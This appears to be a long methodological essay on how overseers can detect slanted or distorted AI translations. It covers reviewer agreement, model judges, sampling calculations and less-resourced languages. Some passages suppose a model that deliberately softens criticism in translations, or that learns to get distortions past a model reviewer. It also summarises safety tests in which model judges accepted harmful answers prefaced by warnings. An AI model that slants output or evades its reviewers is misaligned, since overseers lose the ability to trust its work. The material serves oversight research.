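In a Brazilian study, *Cross-cultural adaptation of the Social and Emotional Questionnaire on Dementia* (Belfort, Bramham and colleagues, 2015), a committee of eight health professionals examined a Portuguese translation along with its back-translation and found the two versions equivalent. But when the researchers tested the questionnaire, 12 of 15 people with dementia and 7 of their 15 caregivers thought an item about "affective relationships" was about sex. The researchers changed it to "friendships", and a new committee of five psychologists, all fluent in both languages, reviewed the questionnaire. Twenty more people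 then tried it and understood every item.

One error remained in two items about recognising emotions, where "disgusted" had become *chateado*, which means "upset". The English questionnaire's author noticed it after the researchers sent the final version and a new back-translation. The author knew that the items covered five basic emotions, including disgust. Trying out the questionnaire could not have exposed the error, because *chateado* is an ordinary word that makes sense in the sentence. The bilingual psychologists could have seen the difference, but apparently did not think it mattered. Back-translation was useful here because it let someone who knew the purpose of the text take part in the review.

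### How far professional reviewers agree

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have measured how often two professionals mark the same errors. The usual measure is F1, which for two reviewers is

F1 = 2 × (marks in common) / (first reviewer's marks + second reviewer's marks).

If each marks ten errors and they have five in common, F1 is 0.5.

In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) calculated this for English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations, each of which had three independent sets of human marks. They also had four language models mark the same texts. The table gives the results for people and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that came closest to the human results on most measures.

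| What both had to mark | Two people | Gemini and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Any error in an overlapping place | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| A major error | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| A minor error | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| A mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| An omission | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| An addition | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Wording inappropriate for the context | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| A wrong register | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The top row counts two marks as matching if they share even a single character. In the lower rows, reviewers must also give the error the same label, so they may have noticed the same register problem despite an F1 of zero, with one calling it a mistranslation and another awkward style. The low figures for minor errors and inappropriate wording are still a problem for anyone looking for a slant, because a change from "crowd" to "mob" would probably fall under one of these headings.

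Agreement between reviewers can be considerably better. In *LQM* (2026), which proposes a scheme similar to MQM, two annotators marked the same 377 translations and reached an F1 of 0.82 for overlapping errors. They agreed less on severity, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43, than on the broad category of error, with a kappa of 0.68 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). F1 fell to 0.39 when a match required the same place, detailed type and severity. Overseers can therefore rely more on reviewers to point to a suspicious passage than to say how serious it is.

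Percentage agreement can be misleading when problems are rare. In the Portuguese translation study by Gregório and colleagues, ten experts rated each of 44 items as clear or unclear. Overall agreement was 93 per cent, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.03. The experts called an item unclear in just 16 of their 440 ratings. If those 16 ratings had been scattered at random, two experts would still have agreed about 93 per cent of the time, because both would nearly always have said "clear". When one expert called an item unclear, the chance that another given expert did too was 7 per cent.

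Gregório and colleagues are right to find the high agreement reassuring about the quality of the questionnaire, but the 7 per cent is the relevant figure for judging whether reviewers can detect a rare problem. The experts were rating clarity, on which tastes differ, so reviewers looking for changed meaning may agree more. An overseer should still check how often two reviewers find the same shifts, leaving out sentences in which neither found any.

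### What a second reading finds

In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators reviewed news translations that they or their colleagues had already marked. They could delete, change or add marks, and did not know who had made the earlier ones.

| Second reading, as a percentage of the earlier marks | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Same reviewer: deleted | 10.9 | 10.2 |
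| Same reviewer: added | 30.1 | 41.0 |
| Different reviewer: deleted | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| Different reviewer: added | 59.2 | 54.6 |

For every 100 errors that one person had marked in a Chinese–English translation, a colleague kept or amended about 75 and added 59. The first reviewer had therefore found only about 56 per cent of the errors on the final list, compared with about 59 per cent for English–German. These counts include many trivial errors, so the first reviewer may well have caught a larger share of the serious ones.

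Reviewers also agreed more after the second reading. Riley and colleagues compared the marks character by character and found an F1 of 0.31 to 0.35 between separate first readings, and 0.36 to 0.39 when both sets of marks had been through a second reading. The two sets came from different reviewers, so the gain did not come from copying one another.

Tiredness may explain some of the errors that reviewers added to their own work, though the experiment did not measure it. Reviewers may also apply a stricter standard when they read a translation again. A reviewer who reads a fluent target sentence first may take its meaning for granted and then skim the source for confirmation. It helps to go through each passage twice, from source to target to find omissions and from target to source to find additions. An overseer can give each reviewer the passages in a different random order, so that the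 same topic does not always come at the end of the day.

A second reviewer may defer to the first. Riley and colleagues tested this by adding false marks, each labelling a random word or two as a major error. Reviewers left 12.8 per cent of these unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8 per cent in English–German. One English–German reviewer kept 78.8 per cent. It is probably best for each reviewer to read the text without seeing any marks before looking at a colleague's.

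An overseer can test bilingual reviewers by planting known shifts of meaning in the translations and recording what share each reviewer catches. The results can also show whether that share falls towards the end of a long session. Without planted shifts, a report of no problems could mean that the translations were good or that the reviewer had stopped reading carefully.

### Reviewers with something at stake

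Suppose a model translating criticism of a government softens it in 50 sentences and sharpens it in another 50. A reviewer who dislikes the government is alert to softening and catches 90 per cent of it, but only 50 per cent of the sharpening. The reviewer therefore reports 45 shifts that favour the government and 25 that harm it. McNemar's statistic is (45 − 25)² / 70, or 5.7, which is above the usual threshold of 3.84, so anyone relying on the review would wrongly conclude that the model's translations favour the government.

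Even an honest reviewer can miss changes of meaning that favour their own views, because people are less likely to question a sentence they agree with. An overseer can detect this by planting equal numbers of shifts in each direction and comparing how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 90 per cent of the planted shifts in one direction and 50 per cent in the other, and finds 45 and 25 real shifts in the AI output, dividing 45 by 0.9 and 25 by 0.5 gives the true count of 50 in each direction. Recruiting reviewers with opposing views also helps, as long as they mark the texts separately.

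Reviewers can disagree because of where they live as well as because of their politics. In a test of AI safety in ten languages, Canadian evaluators translated requests into Hong Kong Cantonese and then judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One request was meant to get a model to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. A reviewer somewhere with a longer copyright term could have judged the same answer differently and been equally correct.

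When each language has only one reviewer, differences between reviewers can't be separated from differences in the model's behaviour. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), professional linguists marked errors in translated test questions, with one annotator for each language. If the German annotator was stricter than the Spanish one, the German translations would look worse.

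Adding a second reviewer doesn't help much if both depend on the same people. Two employees of the developer may both hesitate to report embarrassing findings. Exiles may share one view of the government they fled, while reviewers who still live under it may be afraid to report that a criticism was softened. Two freelancers may work for the same agency and follow its house style. Such ties are hard to avoid for languages with few professional reviewers, but an overseer can at least record who pays each reviewer and how they were recruited.

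Payment can also affect what reviewers submit. Burkert and colleagues paid linguists to write difficult sentences for M-GATE's grammar test, but only for sentences that fooled enough language models. They recognised that this tempted the linguists to submit doubtful sentences, so two other linguists checked every one, and the checks removed about one in six. A reviewer paid for each error found would be similarly tempted to report doubtful errors, while one paid by the page would have a reason to find few.

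### Human and model judges in the joint tests

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model judges in the ten-language test that included the Cantonese requests. The participants belong to an international network of AI safety institutes and similar government bodies, including those of Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They sent two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, requests involving crime, private information, copyright and attempts to get round the models' safeguards. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language then judged it too.

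The model judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin Chinese. The figures for Farsi, French and Korean were between 6 and 9 per cent, and those for the other four languages were 5 per cent or less. In the most common type of disagreement, the answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the model judge accepted it because of the warning. For example, one user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named man's hair. The answer explained what the sample would need and recommended consulting a lawyer. The model judge accepted it, but the human reviewer thought its tone and detail encouraged the test.

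These figures do not give the model judge's error rate, because the human reviewers could be wrong too. Vij and colleagues mention that reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same request again, and that most languages had few reviewers and little cross-checking. The reviewers also had to explain their disagreements with the model, so they must have seen its verdicts at some stage. If they saw them before deciding, they may have accepted some they would otherwise have rejected. Vij and colleagues recommend more diverse reviewers, cross-checking and blind testing.

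A later joint test covered agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives the results for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. One model judge disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23 per cent of cases and another in about 28 per cent. The model judges were more lenient than the reviewers in most languages. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), adds that disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most types of risk, and that in Mandarin Chinese both model judges were stricter than the reviewers.

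A judge that is lenient in Telugu and strict in Mandarin will make an agent look safer in Telugu even if the agent behaves identically in both languages. If an overseer used such a judge to compare a model's answers across languages, the results would reflect the judge's inconsistency as well as any differences in the model's answers.

Both tests measured whether answers and actions were safe, not whether translations were faithful. The judges' main fault is still relevant, because a translation can also look acceptable but be wrong in a detail that changes its effect.

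### Can a model replace the reviewer?

The case for using models as bilingual reviewers looks quite good for major errors. In the comparison by Almaghout and colleagues, Gemini agreed with a human reviewer almost as often as two human reviewers agreed with each other. Models are also cheap and can work continuously, so an overseer can run several on every translation instead of a sample.

The models did much worse on small errors. Gemini agreed with people on minor errors about half as much as two people agreed with each other, and the other three models agreed even less. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached an F1 of only 0.06 for omissions, against 0.36 for people. At least 80 per cent of the positions the models gave for their marks did not match the words they had quoted, so Almaghout and colleagues had to search the text for those words. Stronger models than these were available in 2026. Two of the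 four ran with extended reasoning switched off, and a third ran with it set to low.

Burkert and colleagues tested many stronger models on a simpler task. In the grammar part of M-GATE, models judge whether a sentence contains a mistake. The test has 100 sentences in each of 30 languages, and half of them are correct. Linguists wrote the sentences to be difficult and kept only those that at least two of five language models misjudged.

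The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient. If TP and FN are the numbers of faulty sentences that a model flags and misses, and TN and FP the numbers of correct sentences that it passes and wrongly flags, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged 78 per cent of the faulty sentences and passed 58 per cent of the correct ones. Out of 50 of each, that is 39 and 29, so

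MCC = (39 × 29 − 21 × 11) / √(60 × 50 × 50 × 40) ≈ 0.37.

Its reported score averages 0.36 across the languages. The median model scored −0.02, no better than guessing. On average, models flagged 44 per cent of the faulty sentences and passed 54 per cent of the correct ones, so they tended to accept bad text. Burkert and colleagues found further evidence of this tendency: in most languages, the linguists had more difficulty writing correct sentences that models would flag than faulty ones that models would accept.

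On ordinary sentences not selected for difficulty, the models that Burkert and colleagues retested scored between 0.68 and 0.94, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 0.94. These scores are the better guide to accidental errors, which are a mixture of easy and hard ones. A system that had learned through training to get distortions past a model reviewer would produce the kinds that reviewer misses. The linguists chose their sentences in the same way, so the score of 0.36 is a closer comparison for such a system.

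Neither score measures the ability to detect changed meaning. A slanted translation is usually grammatical, and a model that overlooks a wrong case ending in Czech might still notice that a sentence no longer mentions the police. The grammar test does show that a model can write a language fluently and still judge text in it poorly.

Agreement among model judges is not good evidence that they are right, either. Burkert and colleagues had three linguists and three models score the same round trips. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.82 for the models and 0.69 for the linguists. Language models tend to make the same errors, which may explain some of the models' higher agreement.

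The case for using models is stronger when they assist reviewers. Riley and colleagues gave some reviewers a list of errors marked by a model instead of by a colleague. On average, the reviewers deleted roughly a quarter of these marks and added between 1.7 and 2.0 new ones for each mark on the list. Their final marks agreed better with the most carefully checked human marks than did those of reviewers who started without a list, and the work took 2 to 12 per cent less time. But the model's list could steer a reviewer's attention. If it contained only softened criticisms because the model failed to detect sharpened ones, the reviewer might look harder for more softening. Reading the text before consulting the list would take longer but would reduce this risk.

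### How many sentences to review

Suppose that a model distorts a share *r* of sentences and that reviewers catch a share *c* of the distortions. The chance that they find at least one in a random sample of *n* sentences is

1 − (1 − *rc*)ⁿ.

For this to reach 95 per cent, *n* must be at least

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *rc*).

If the model distorts 1 per cent of sentences, reviewers who catch every distortion need to read 299 sentences to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If they catch 70 per cent of distortions, they need to read 427. The same calculation works for back-translation if the catch rate is the share of distortions that the return translation exposes and the comparer notices.

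| Check | Share of distortions caught | Sentences needed |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect reviewer | 100% | 299 |
| Two reviewers who each catch 70% independently | 91% | 328 |
| One reviewer who catches 70% | 70% | 427 |
| Back-translation: 60% exposed, 80% of those noticed | 48% | 623 |
| Back-translation: 20% exposed, 80% of those noticed | 16% | 1,871 |

Two reviewers need a smaller sample than one, but they read 656 sentences in total. If the only aim is to find one distortion, giving a single reviewer 427 sentences is more efficient. Double reading is mainly useful for estimating *c*, so a sensible compromise is to have a second reviewer read only part of the sample.

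In a cross-language comparison, *n* is the number of questions. If a distortion is equally strong in every language, *c* is zero and asking more questions will never expose it. The same is true of back-translation when the return translator always reverses the forward translator's change.

If a reviewer with a 70 per cent catch rate finds nothing in 427 sentences, a distortion rate of 1 per cent or more is unlikely. A rate of 0.3 per cent is still quite possible, because the reviewer would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding nothing. The calculation assumes that the sentences are independent. If distortions cluster in a few documents, 427 sentences from 20 reports are weaker evidence than one sentence from each of 427 reports.

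Finding one distortion doesn't establish a slant. For that, the overseer needs enough shifts to see whether they favour one side. Suppose that reviewers find 40 shifts with a direction, and 28 of them favour the government. If each shift were equally likely to go either way, the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be

2 × [C(40, 28) + C(40, 29) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.017,

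where C(40, 28) is the number of ways to choose 28 shifts out of 40. This is the sign test, an exact version of McNemar's test. A split of 27 to 13 would also pass the usual threshold of 0.05, while 26 to 14 would not.

If 1 per cent of sentences contain a shift and a reviewer catches 70 per cent of those, the reviewer would have to read about 5,700 sentences to collect 40 shifts. Even then, if 70 per cent of the model's shifts favoured the government, the test would miss the slant about three times in ten. An overseer can reduce the reading by using back-translation or a model to pick out suspicious sentences for the reviewers, provided this screening is equally good at finding shifts in both directions.

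### Sampling by topic

A slant may affect only a few subjects. Suppose that 2 per cent of a model's translations are about protests and that the model softens 10 per cent of the sentences in them, or 0.2 per cent of all sentences. A reviewer who catches 70 per cent of softened sentences would need a random sample of 2,139 sentences to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the overseer samples only translations about protests, 42 sentences are enough.

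The overseer has to guess which topics to examine, but can check ten topics at 42 sentences each with 420 sentences, slightly fewer than the 427 in the general sample above. A reasonable plan is to choose topics in which the developer, the operator or a government has a stake, and to add a smaller random sample of everything else in case the guesses are wrong. Cross-language comparisons need the same sampling, since a model can answer consistently about public transport but inconsistently about a disputed election.

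Testing many topics makes false alarms more likely. If an overseer applies the 0.05 threshold to ten topics on which the model has no slant, the chance that at least one will appear slanted can be as high as 40 per cent. Dividing the threshold by ten, to 0.005, removes most of this risk. The split of 28 to 12 would then not be enough, and at least 30 of the 40 shifts would have to favour the same side. Alternatively, the overseer can treat the first result as provisional and test that topic again on a new sample, preferably with different reviewers.

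## Less-resourced languages

A less-resourced language has little digital text, little evaluation data and few professional reviewers. Translation software now reaches many such languages. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (Bapna, Caswell and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google added 24 languages to its translation service. *HydraQE* (2026), a paper on scoring speech translation, cites work on machine translation for 1,600 languages. Checking this output is harder, because each check needs a competent return translator, a judge model that works well in the language, or a bilingual reviewer with time to read hundreds of sentences. For Fijian or Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, an overseer may have none of these.

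A language can have many speakers but little data. Bapna and colleagues point out that before 2022, Google's translation service covered Corsican and Frisian, each with fewer than a million native speakers, but not Bhojpuri, which has about 51 million.

### Round-trip scores by language

M-GATE uses the same English sentences for every language, so its scores can be compared across languages. Burkert and colleagues averaged the scores of all the models they tested on the harder half of the sentences, then compared each language's average with its share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The correlation between the score and the logarithm of that share was 0.86 (95 per cent interval 0.73 to 0.94). Each tenfold drop in a language's share therefore tends to lower its score by roughly the same number of points.

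| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl (%) | Average score (0 to 1) | Same score on the judges' scale (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 0.88 | 4.5 |
| French | 310 | 4.61 | 0.87 | 4.5 |
| Maltese | 0.52 | 0.003 | 0.74 | 4.0 |
| Guarani | 6 | 0.001 | 0.31 | 2.2 |
| Quechua (Cusco-Collao) | under 1 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 2.2 |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001 | 0.29 | 2.2 |

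A score of 2 on the judges' scale means that a substantial part of the meaning is missing or wrong, so the average Fijian round trip is close to useless for checking subtle changes of meaning.

Maltese scores far higher than its presence on the web would predict. Burkert and colleagues suggest that the reason is institutional support, because Maltese is an official language of the European Union and models can therefore learn from carefully translated documents. To judge whether back-translation will work in a language, an overseer should ask how much professionally translated text exists in it, as well as how much text exists overall.

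The average score for the ten least-resourced languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 across successive model releases, while the average for the best-resourced languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models score about 0.74 on the least-resourced group, which matches the average for Maltese. These figures compare different models released at different times, few of them before 2025, so the start of the trend is uncertain. Some of the gain could also come from return translations that repair more errors.

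The problem lies in the translations rather than the judging. The judges' scores correlated with the linguists' almost as well for the least-resourced languages (0.78) as for the best-resourced (0.80), which makes sense because both groups read only English.

*Lost in Translation* shows a steeper fall, because its texts pass through four languages before they return to English. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* reports the percentage of texts that reach the pass mark of 80 MQM points:

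| Languages in the chain | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource (three chains) | 97.0 | 89.0 |
| Medium-resource (three chains) | 94.7 | 81.3 |
| Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic | 78.5 | 60.0 |
| Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani | 40.0 | 4.0 |
| Average of the last two chains | 59.2 | 32.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash was the best model overall, and Gemma 4 31B came second on the low-resource chains. Small failures compound over the five translations in a chain. If each translation has the same independent chance of spoiling a text, a pass rate of 97.0 per cent means that each step spoils 0.6 per cent of texts, and a pass rate of 59.2 per cent means that each step spoils about 10 per cent. Translating a document directly from English into Amharic is therefore less risky than the chain's score suggests, though the chain doesn't measure how much less.

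### When the return translator is weak

In less-resourced languages, a back-translation is more likely to garble sentences that were fine than to hide a change of meaning behind fluent wording, which is the main worry in well-resourced languages. Because of the garbling, the overseer sees differences almost everywhere.

Each column below assumes 10,000 translated sentences. In the first two, 5 per cent of the sentences contain a shift in meaning. With a strong return translator, the overseer flags 80 per cent of the shifted sentences and 5 per cent of the faithful ones. With a weak one, the overseer flags 90 per cent of the shifted sentences but also 70 per cent of the faithful ones. In the third column, the forward translation is worse too, and 20 per cent of the sentences contain a shift.

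| | Strong return, 5% shifted | Weak return, 5% shifted | Weak return, 20% shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted sentences flagged | 400 | 450 | 1,800 |
| Faithful sentences flagged | 475 | 6,650 | 5,600 |
| Flags that are real | 45.7% | 6.3% | 24.3% |
| Passed sentences that are still shifted | 1.1% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The weak return translator exposes more shifts than the strong one, but it is almost no help in choosing which sentences a bilingual reviewer should read. In the second column, 6.3 per cent of flagged sentences contain a shift, compared with 5 per cent of sentences chosen at random. The overseer may also get used to blaming odd English on the return translator, and so dismiss real shifts.

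A low score also doesn't show which translation failed. If half the sentences come back intact, the errors may all be in the forward translation, all in the return translation, or split between them, with each getting about 30 per cent of sentences wrong.

An overseer can separate errors in the forward translation from errors in the return translation by testing the return translator on text that people have translated well. Suppose it preserves the meaning of 50 per cent of 200 professionally translated sentences, and 40 per cent of the AI system's own sentences keep their meaning through the round trip. If the two translations fail independently, the forward translation preserves the meaning of about 0.40 / 0.50 = 80 per cent of sentences. This estimate is rough because, with only 200 test sentences, the true value of the 50 per cent figure could be between 43 and 57 per cent, which puts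 the forward translation between 70 and 93 per cent. It is still much more informative than the round-trip score of 40 per cent, which alone would make the forward translation look bad.

### Google's filtered round trip

Bapna and colleagues wanted to know how well their model translated more than 1,000 languages, but they had reference translations for only 38. For the rest, they translated English sentences into each language and back, and scored the result with chrF. Models could score well by copying the English or translating into a better-known language, so they used a language-identification program to discard any intermediate translation that was not in the right language. If fewer than 10 per cent of a language's translations passed, they gave it no score, which left 630 languages.

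They used two versions of the score. The loose version averages only the sentences that pass the filter. The strict version multiplies that average by the share of sentences that passed, so a system loses points for translating into the wrong language. They tested both versions by correlating them with ordinary chrF scores computed against human reference translations in 30 languages.

| Version of the round-trip score | Correlation with quality into the language | Correlation with quality into English |
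|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Loose, distilled models only | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Strict | 0.12 | −0.28 |

Distilled models are smaller models trained on the output of a larger one. The most impressive figure in the table, 0.80, is for translation into English. The middle column is the relevant one for an English-speaking overseer who wants to check text that a model has written in another language, and no correlation there exceeds 0.46. With 30 languages, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.36 to pass the usual test of significance. The negative figure may well be due to chance, but it is still no evidence that the strict score works.

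Bapna and colleagues blame errors in language identification for the strict version's failure. Their program often labelled Bosnian translations as Croatian, which lowered Bosnian's score even though the two are frequently indistinguishable in writing. They advise readers to be sceptical of even the loose score, because although a low score probably means poor translation, a high one may mean something else. For example, English written in Cyrillic letters got one of the best scores.

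The filter also can't detect a wrong word in the right language. The models often confused words that occur in similar contexts. For example, a tiger became a "miniature crocodile". The back-translator might make the same mistake.

### Automatic judges in many languages

Using a language model as a bilingual reviewer avoids translating the text back, but the model then has to read the less-resourced language. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested how much five models' verdicts depended on language. They gave each model the same material in several languages, 25 in all, and asked whether an answer, summary or translation was correct. They used Fleiss' kappa to measure how consistent each model's verdicts were across languages, where 1 is again perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

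Fu and Liu give the average kappa as about 0.3, but their detailed results average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Consistency with English was highest for European languages and lowest for less-resourced ones. When Llama 3.3 judged mathematics answers, its English and Telugu verdicts agreed about as often as expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.002. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use.

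These low kappa values exaggerate how much the models' verdicts differed between languages. Fu and Liu had the models judge the reference answers, so every item was correct. Kappa can then be low even when agreement is high, as it was for the experts who rated the Portuguese questionnaire. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7 per cent of the answers, so its verdicts in any two languages must have matched about 95 per cent of the time on average, yet its kappa was 0.14.

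The design also means that the experiment measured only false alarms. GPT-3.5 rejected 6 per cent of correct translations between well-known languages such as German and Chinese, GPT-4o rejected 14 per cent and Llama 3.3 rejected 46 per cent. The test does not show how often the models would have accepted a wrong translation in Telugu or Swahili, which matters more to an overseer. The models are also old now.

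Fu and Liu suggest taking a majority vote of three open models. On question answering, the vote had a kappa of 0.32, compared with 0.07 for the least consistent model and 0.36 for the most consistent. On translation, the vote did no better than the worst model. Voting mainly helps an overseer who doesn't know which model is a bad judge.

An overseer could find that out by comparing a judge's assessments with people's in the language concerned, but researchers often skip this step where it is most needed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. Of 650 that mentioned model judges, 33 used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. Twenty-three of these compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes not in the languages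 where its reliability was in doubt. In one paper, researchers built a judge for dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but checked it against people only in English. Three others used model judges on Nepali, Yorùbá or a group of languages including Telugu and Swahili without any such check.

No paper in the survey covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language, and the only sub-Saharan African languages covered were Maasai, Swahili and Yorùbá. The survey also criticises a 2026 project in which a language model audited human translations into African languages, because related work had found such audits unreliable unless the model is first given worked examples. If the model is weaker in the language than the translator, acting on its audit could make a good translation worse.

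*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the annual WMT competition, compared systems that score translations, mark their errors or correct them. Handling many different languages remained a major challenge in all three tasks. Large language models did well at ranking whole translation systems, but older metrics that compare the output with a human reference translation were better at scoring single passages. Less-resourced languages have few such references, so an overseer working in one of them often can't use these metrics.

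Automatic scores can also favour systems that optimise for them. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its ranking may favour systems that generate several translations and use a quality-estimation model to pick one. The organisers could correct for this with human ratings, but they collected them for only half of the 30 language pairs. In a language without human ratings, nobody would know whether the leading system translated best or ranked first because it was optimised for the metric.

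### What makes reviewers scarce

Qualified people exist even for small languages. Burkert and colleagues recruited three professional linguists, each with at least five years of experience, for each of M-GATE's 30 languages, including Fijian and Dzongkha. Yet when the team needed to confirm what a model's unclear answer meant, it sometimes had no native-speaker linguist available and used machine translation instead. It is harder for an overseer to find two qualified people who are free in the same month, know the subject, and don't both work for the developer or the government whose treatment is in question.

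In a small market, a developer that commissions most of the paid review work in a language has some influence over the reviewers, even if it never asks for a favourable report. Paying per word also works badly where spelling is unsettled and dictionaries are limited, because a conscientious reviewer spends longer on each sentence and earns less per hour. Paying by the hour, through a body other than the developer, reduces both problems but costs more.

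Reviewers who share a language may speak different varieties of it. M-GATE tests the Quechua of the Cusco region, and a reviewer from Ayacucho could flag wording that is normal in Cusco. The survey of model judges recommends recording which population the human raters represent, because unfamiliarity with a dialect can affect their ratings. For a meaning check, the overseer should also record the variety the intended readers speak, because a word that is neutral in one region and insulting in another changes the meaning for only some readers.

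Some languages have no single standard for checking a text. Burkert and colleagues left out Kurdish because it has two competing standards, Kurmanji and Sorani, two writing systems and no common authority. This was reasonable because a grammar test needs agreed answers, but it means that a benchmark of this kind leaves out the languages in which the choice of script or spelling may be political. For these languages, an overseer needs reviewers from each standard and should expect them to disagree about such choices as well as about errors.

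Many languages are mainly spoken. Comparing two texts side by side doesn't work when few people are used to reading the language and the audience will hear the translation on the radio or from a voice assistant. Instead, a reviewer can listen to the recording and retell each passage in a language the overseer knows. This retelling is also a back-translation, so the reviewer may correct errors without mentioning them. A second listener should therefore retell the passage without having heard the first retelling.

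Communities may also object to what happens to their texts and recordings. To evaluate the models, Burkert and colleagues had to send their private test sentences to the companies that run them, some of which offered no guarantee against using the sentences for training. An overseer who back-translates a community's documents through a commercial model exposes them to the same risk. The overseer should agree with the community beforehand on who will store the texts, which companies may process them and whether the community can withdraw them. These terms can rule out the strongest commercial models and leave a weaker open model running on a local computer, whose translation errors cause false alarms.

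### Remedies and their costs

Working through a related language can make more reviewers available. Bapna and colleagues found that their models often translated better between similar languages than through English. For a Bhojpuri text, an overseer could therefore have the return translator produce Hindi, which far more professional reviewers read. The Hindi could then be compared with a trusted Hindi version of the original, though making that version is the main expense.

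Similarity between two languages helps the translator, but it can also hide a failure. If the supposed Bhojpuri is really Hindi, back-translating it will produce excellent Hindi. Automatic scores have the same weakness. Nigerian Pidgin, which is close to English, scored around 60 on chrF in Google's tests, but human raters judged a fifth of the translations to be nonsense or in the wrong language, and native speakers confirmed that they were unusable. At least one speaker of the target language has to check a sample before anyone relies on a bridge.

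AskQE, an automatic question-and-answer check, answers questions from a back-translation, so a poor back-translation will spoil many of its answers. An overseer can instead put the questions to people who speak only the target language. Someone reads them the translated text, then an interpreter asks what it requires of them, who did what, and what happens if they refuse. The participants needn't be translators or even able to read, so the method suits languages that are mainly spoken. It might have revealed in 1840 what the chiefs at Waitangi thought they were giving up. The method mostly takes interpreter time, and it finds only the changes of meaning that the questions cover. Factual questions tend to miss connotation, so it would help to also ask participants to describe the people in the text in their own words.

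A small test set built by experts costs more at first but can be reused for every new model. Google's sets contained 1,200 sentences per language. A set for checking reviewers can be much smaller. If it contains 100 planted shifts in meaning and a reviewer or judge model catches 70, the true catch rate probably lies between 61 and 79 per cent. The same experts can supply the good translations needed to test the return translator. The set has to stay private because a developer could train on it, but the community whose members wrote it may want to own and publish it.

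Organisations that each need a few days of Tigrinya review a year could share a regional pool of reviewers. This would give the reviewers steadier work and the overseers a record of each person's catch rate. It would also concentrate influence, and if five organisations rely on the same four people, their findings are not independent. Reviewers would also be difficult to keep anonymous, because colleagues in a small profession can often guess who wrote a report.

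Automatic checks are cheap by comparison, but they also cost more in these languages, because providers charge by the token and tokenizers split unfamiliar scripts into many small pieces. Burkert and colleagues found that Khmer costs 2.2 times as much per character as English with Google's tokenizer, and that the same Khmer text can cost roughly six times as much with another provider's.

### Dividing the reviewer hours

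Suppose an overseer can pay for 50 hours of bilingual review, and a reviewer reads 30 sentences an hour and catches 70 per cent of distortions. The first reviewer spends 30 hours checking 900 sentences. A second reviewer spends ten hours rereading part of that sample, with some deliberate changes of meaning mixed in, and the overseer keeps the last ten hours in reserve. At an assumed 50 dollars an hour, the plan costs 2,500 dollars.

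The overseer has listed six sensitive topics, each making up 2 per cent of the model's output, and must decide how to divide the 900 sentences between these topics and a random sample of everything. Two slants are possible. In one, the model softens 10 per cent of the sentences on one of the listed topics. In the other, it softens 0.5 per cent of all sentences, on subjects that the overseer did not think of. The formula for finding at least one distortion gives these chances:

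| Random sentences | Sentences on each listed topic | Chance of finding the listed slant | Chance of finding the unlisted slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0 | 72% | 96% |
| 750 | 25 | 94% | 93% |
| 600 | 50 | 99% | 88% |
| 450 | 75 | over 99% | 79% |
| 0 | 150 | over 99% | 0% |

Moving five of the 30 hours to the listed topics raises the chance of finding the first slant from 72 to 94 per cent and lowers the chance of finding the second by 3 percentage points. Further hours on the topics add little. The best split depends on the assumptions, but some mixture will usually work better than either extreme, because the first few sentences checked on a suspect topic help far more than the last few in a large random sample.

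Finding one softened sentence is only a reason to look further, so the reviewer uses the ten reserved hours to check 300 new sentences on the suspect topic. If the model softens 10 per cent of them, the reviewer should find about 21 of the 30. Even a split of 16 softened to 5 sharpened would be significant at the 0.05 level in a sign test.

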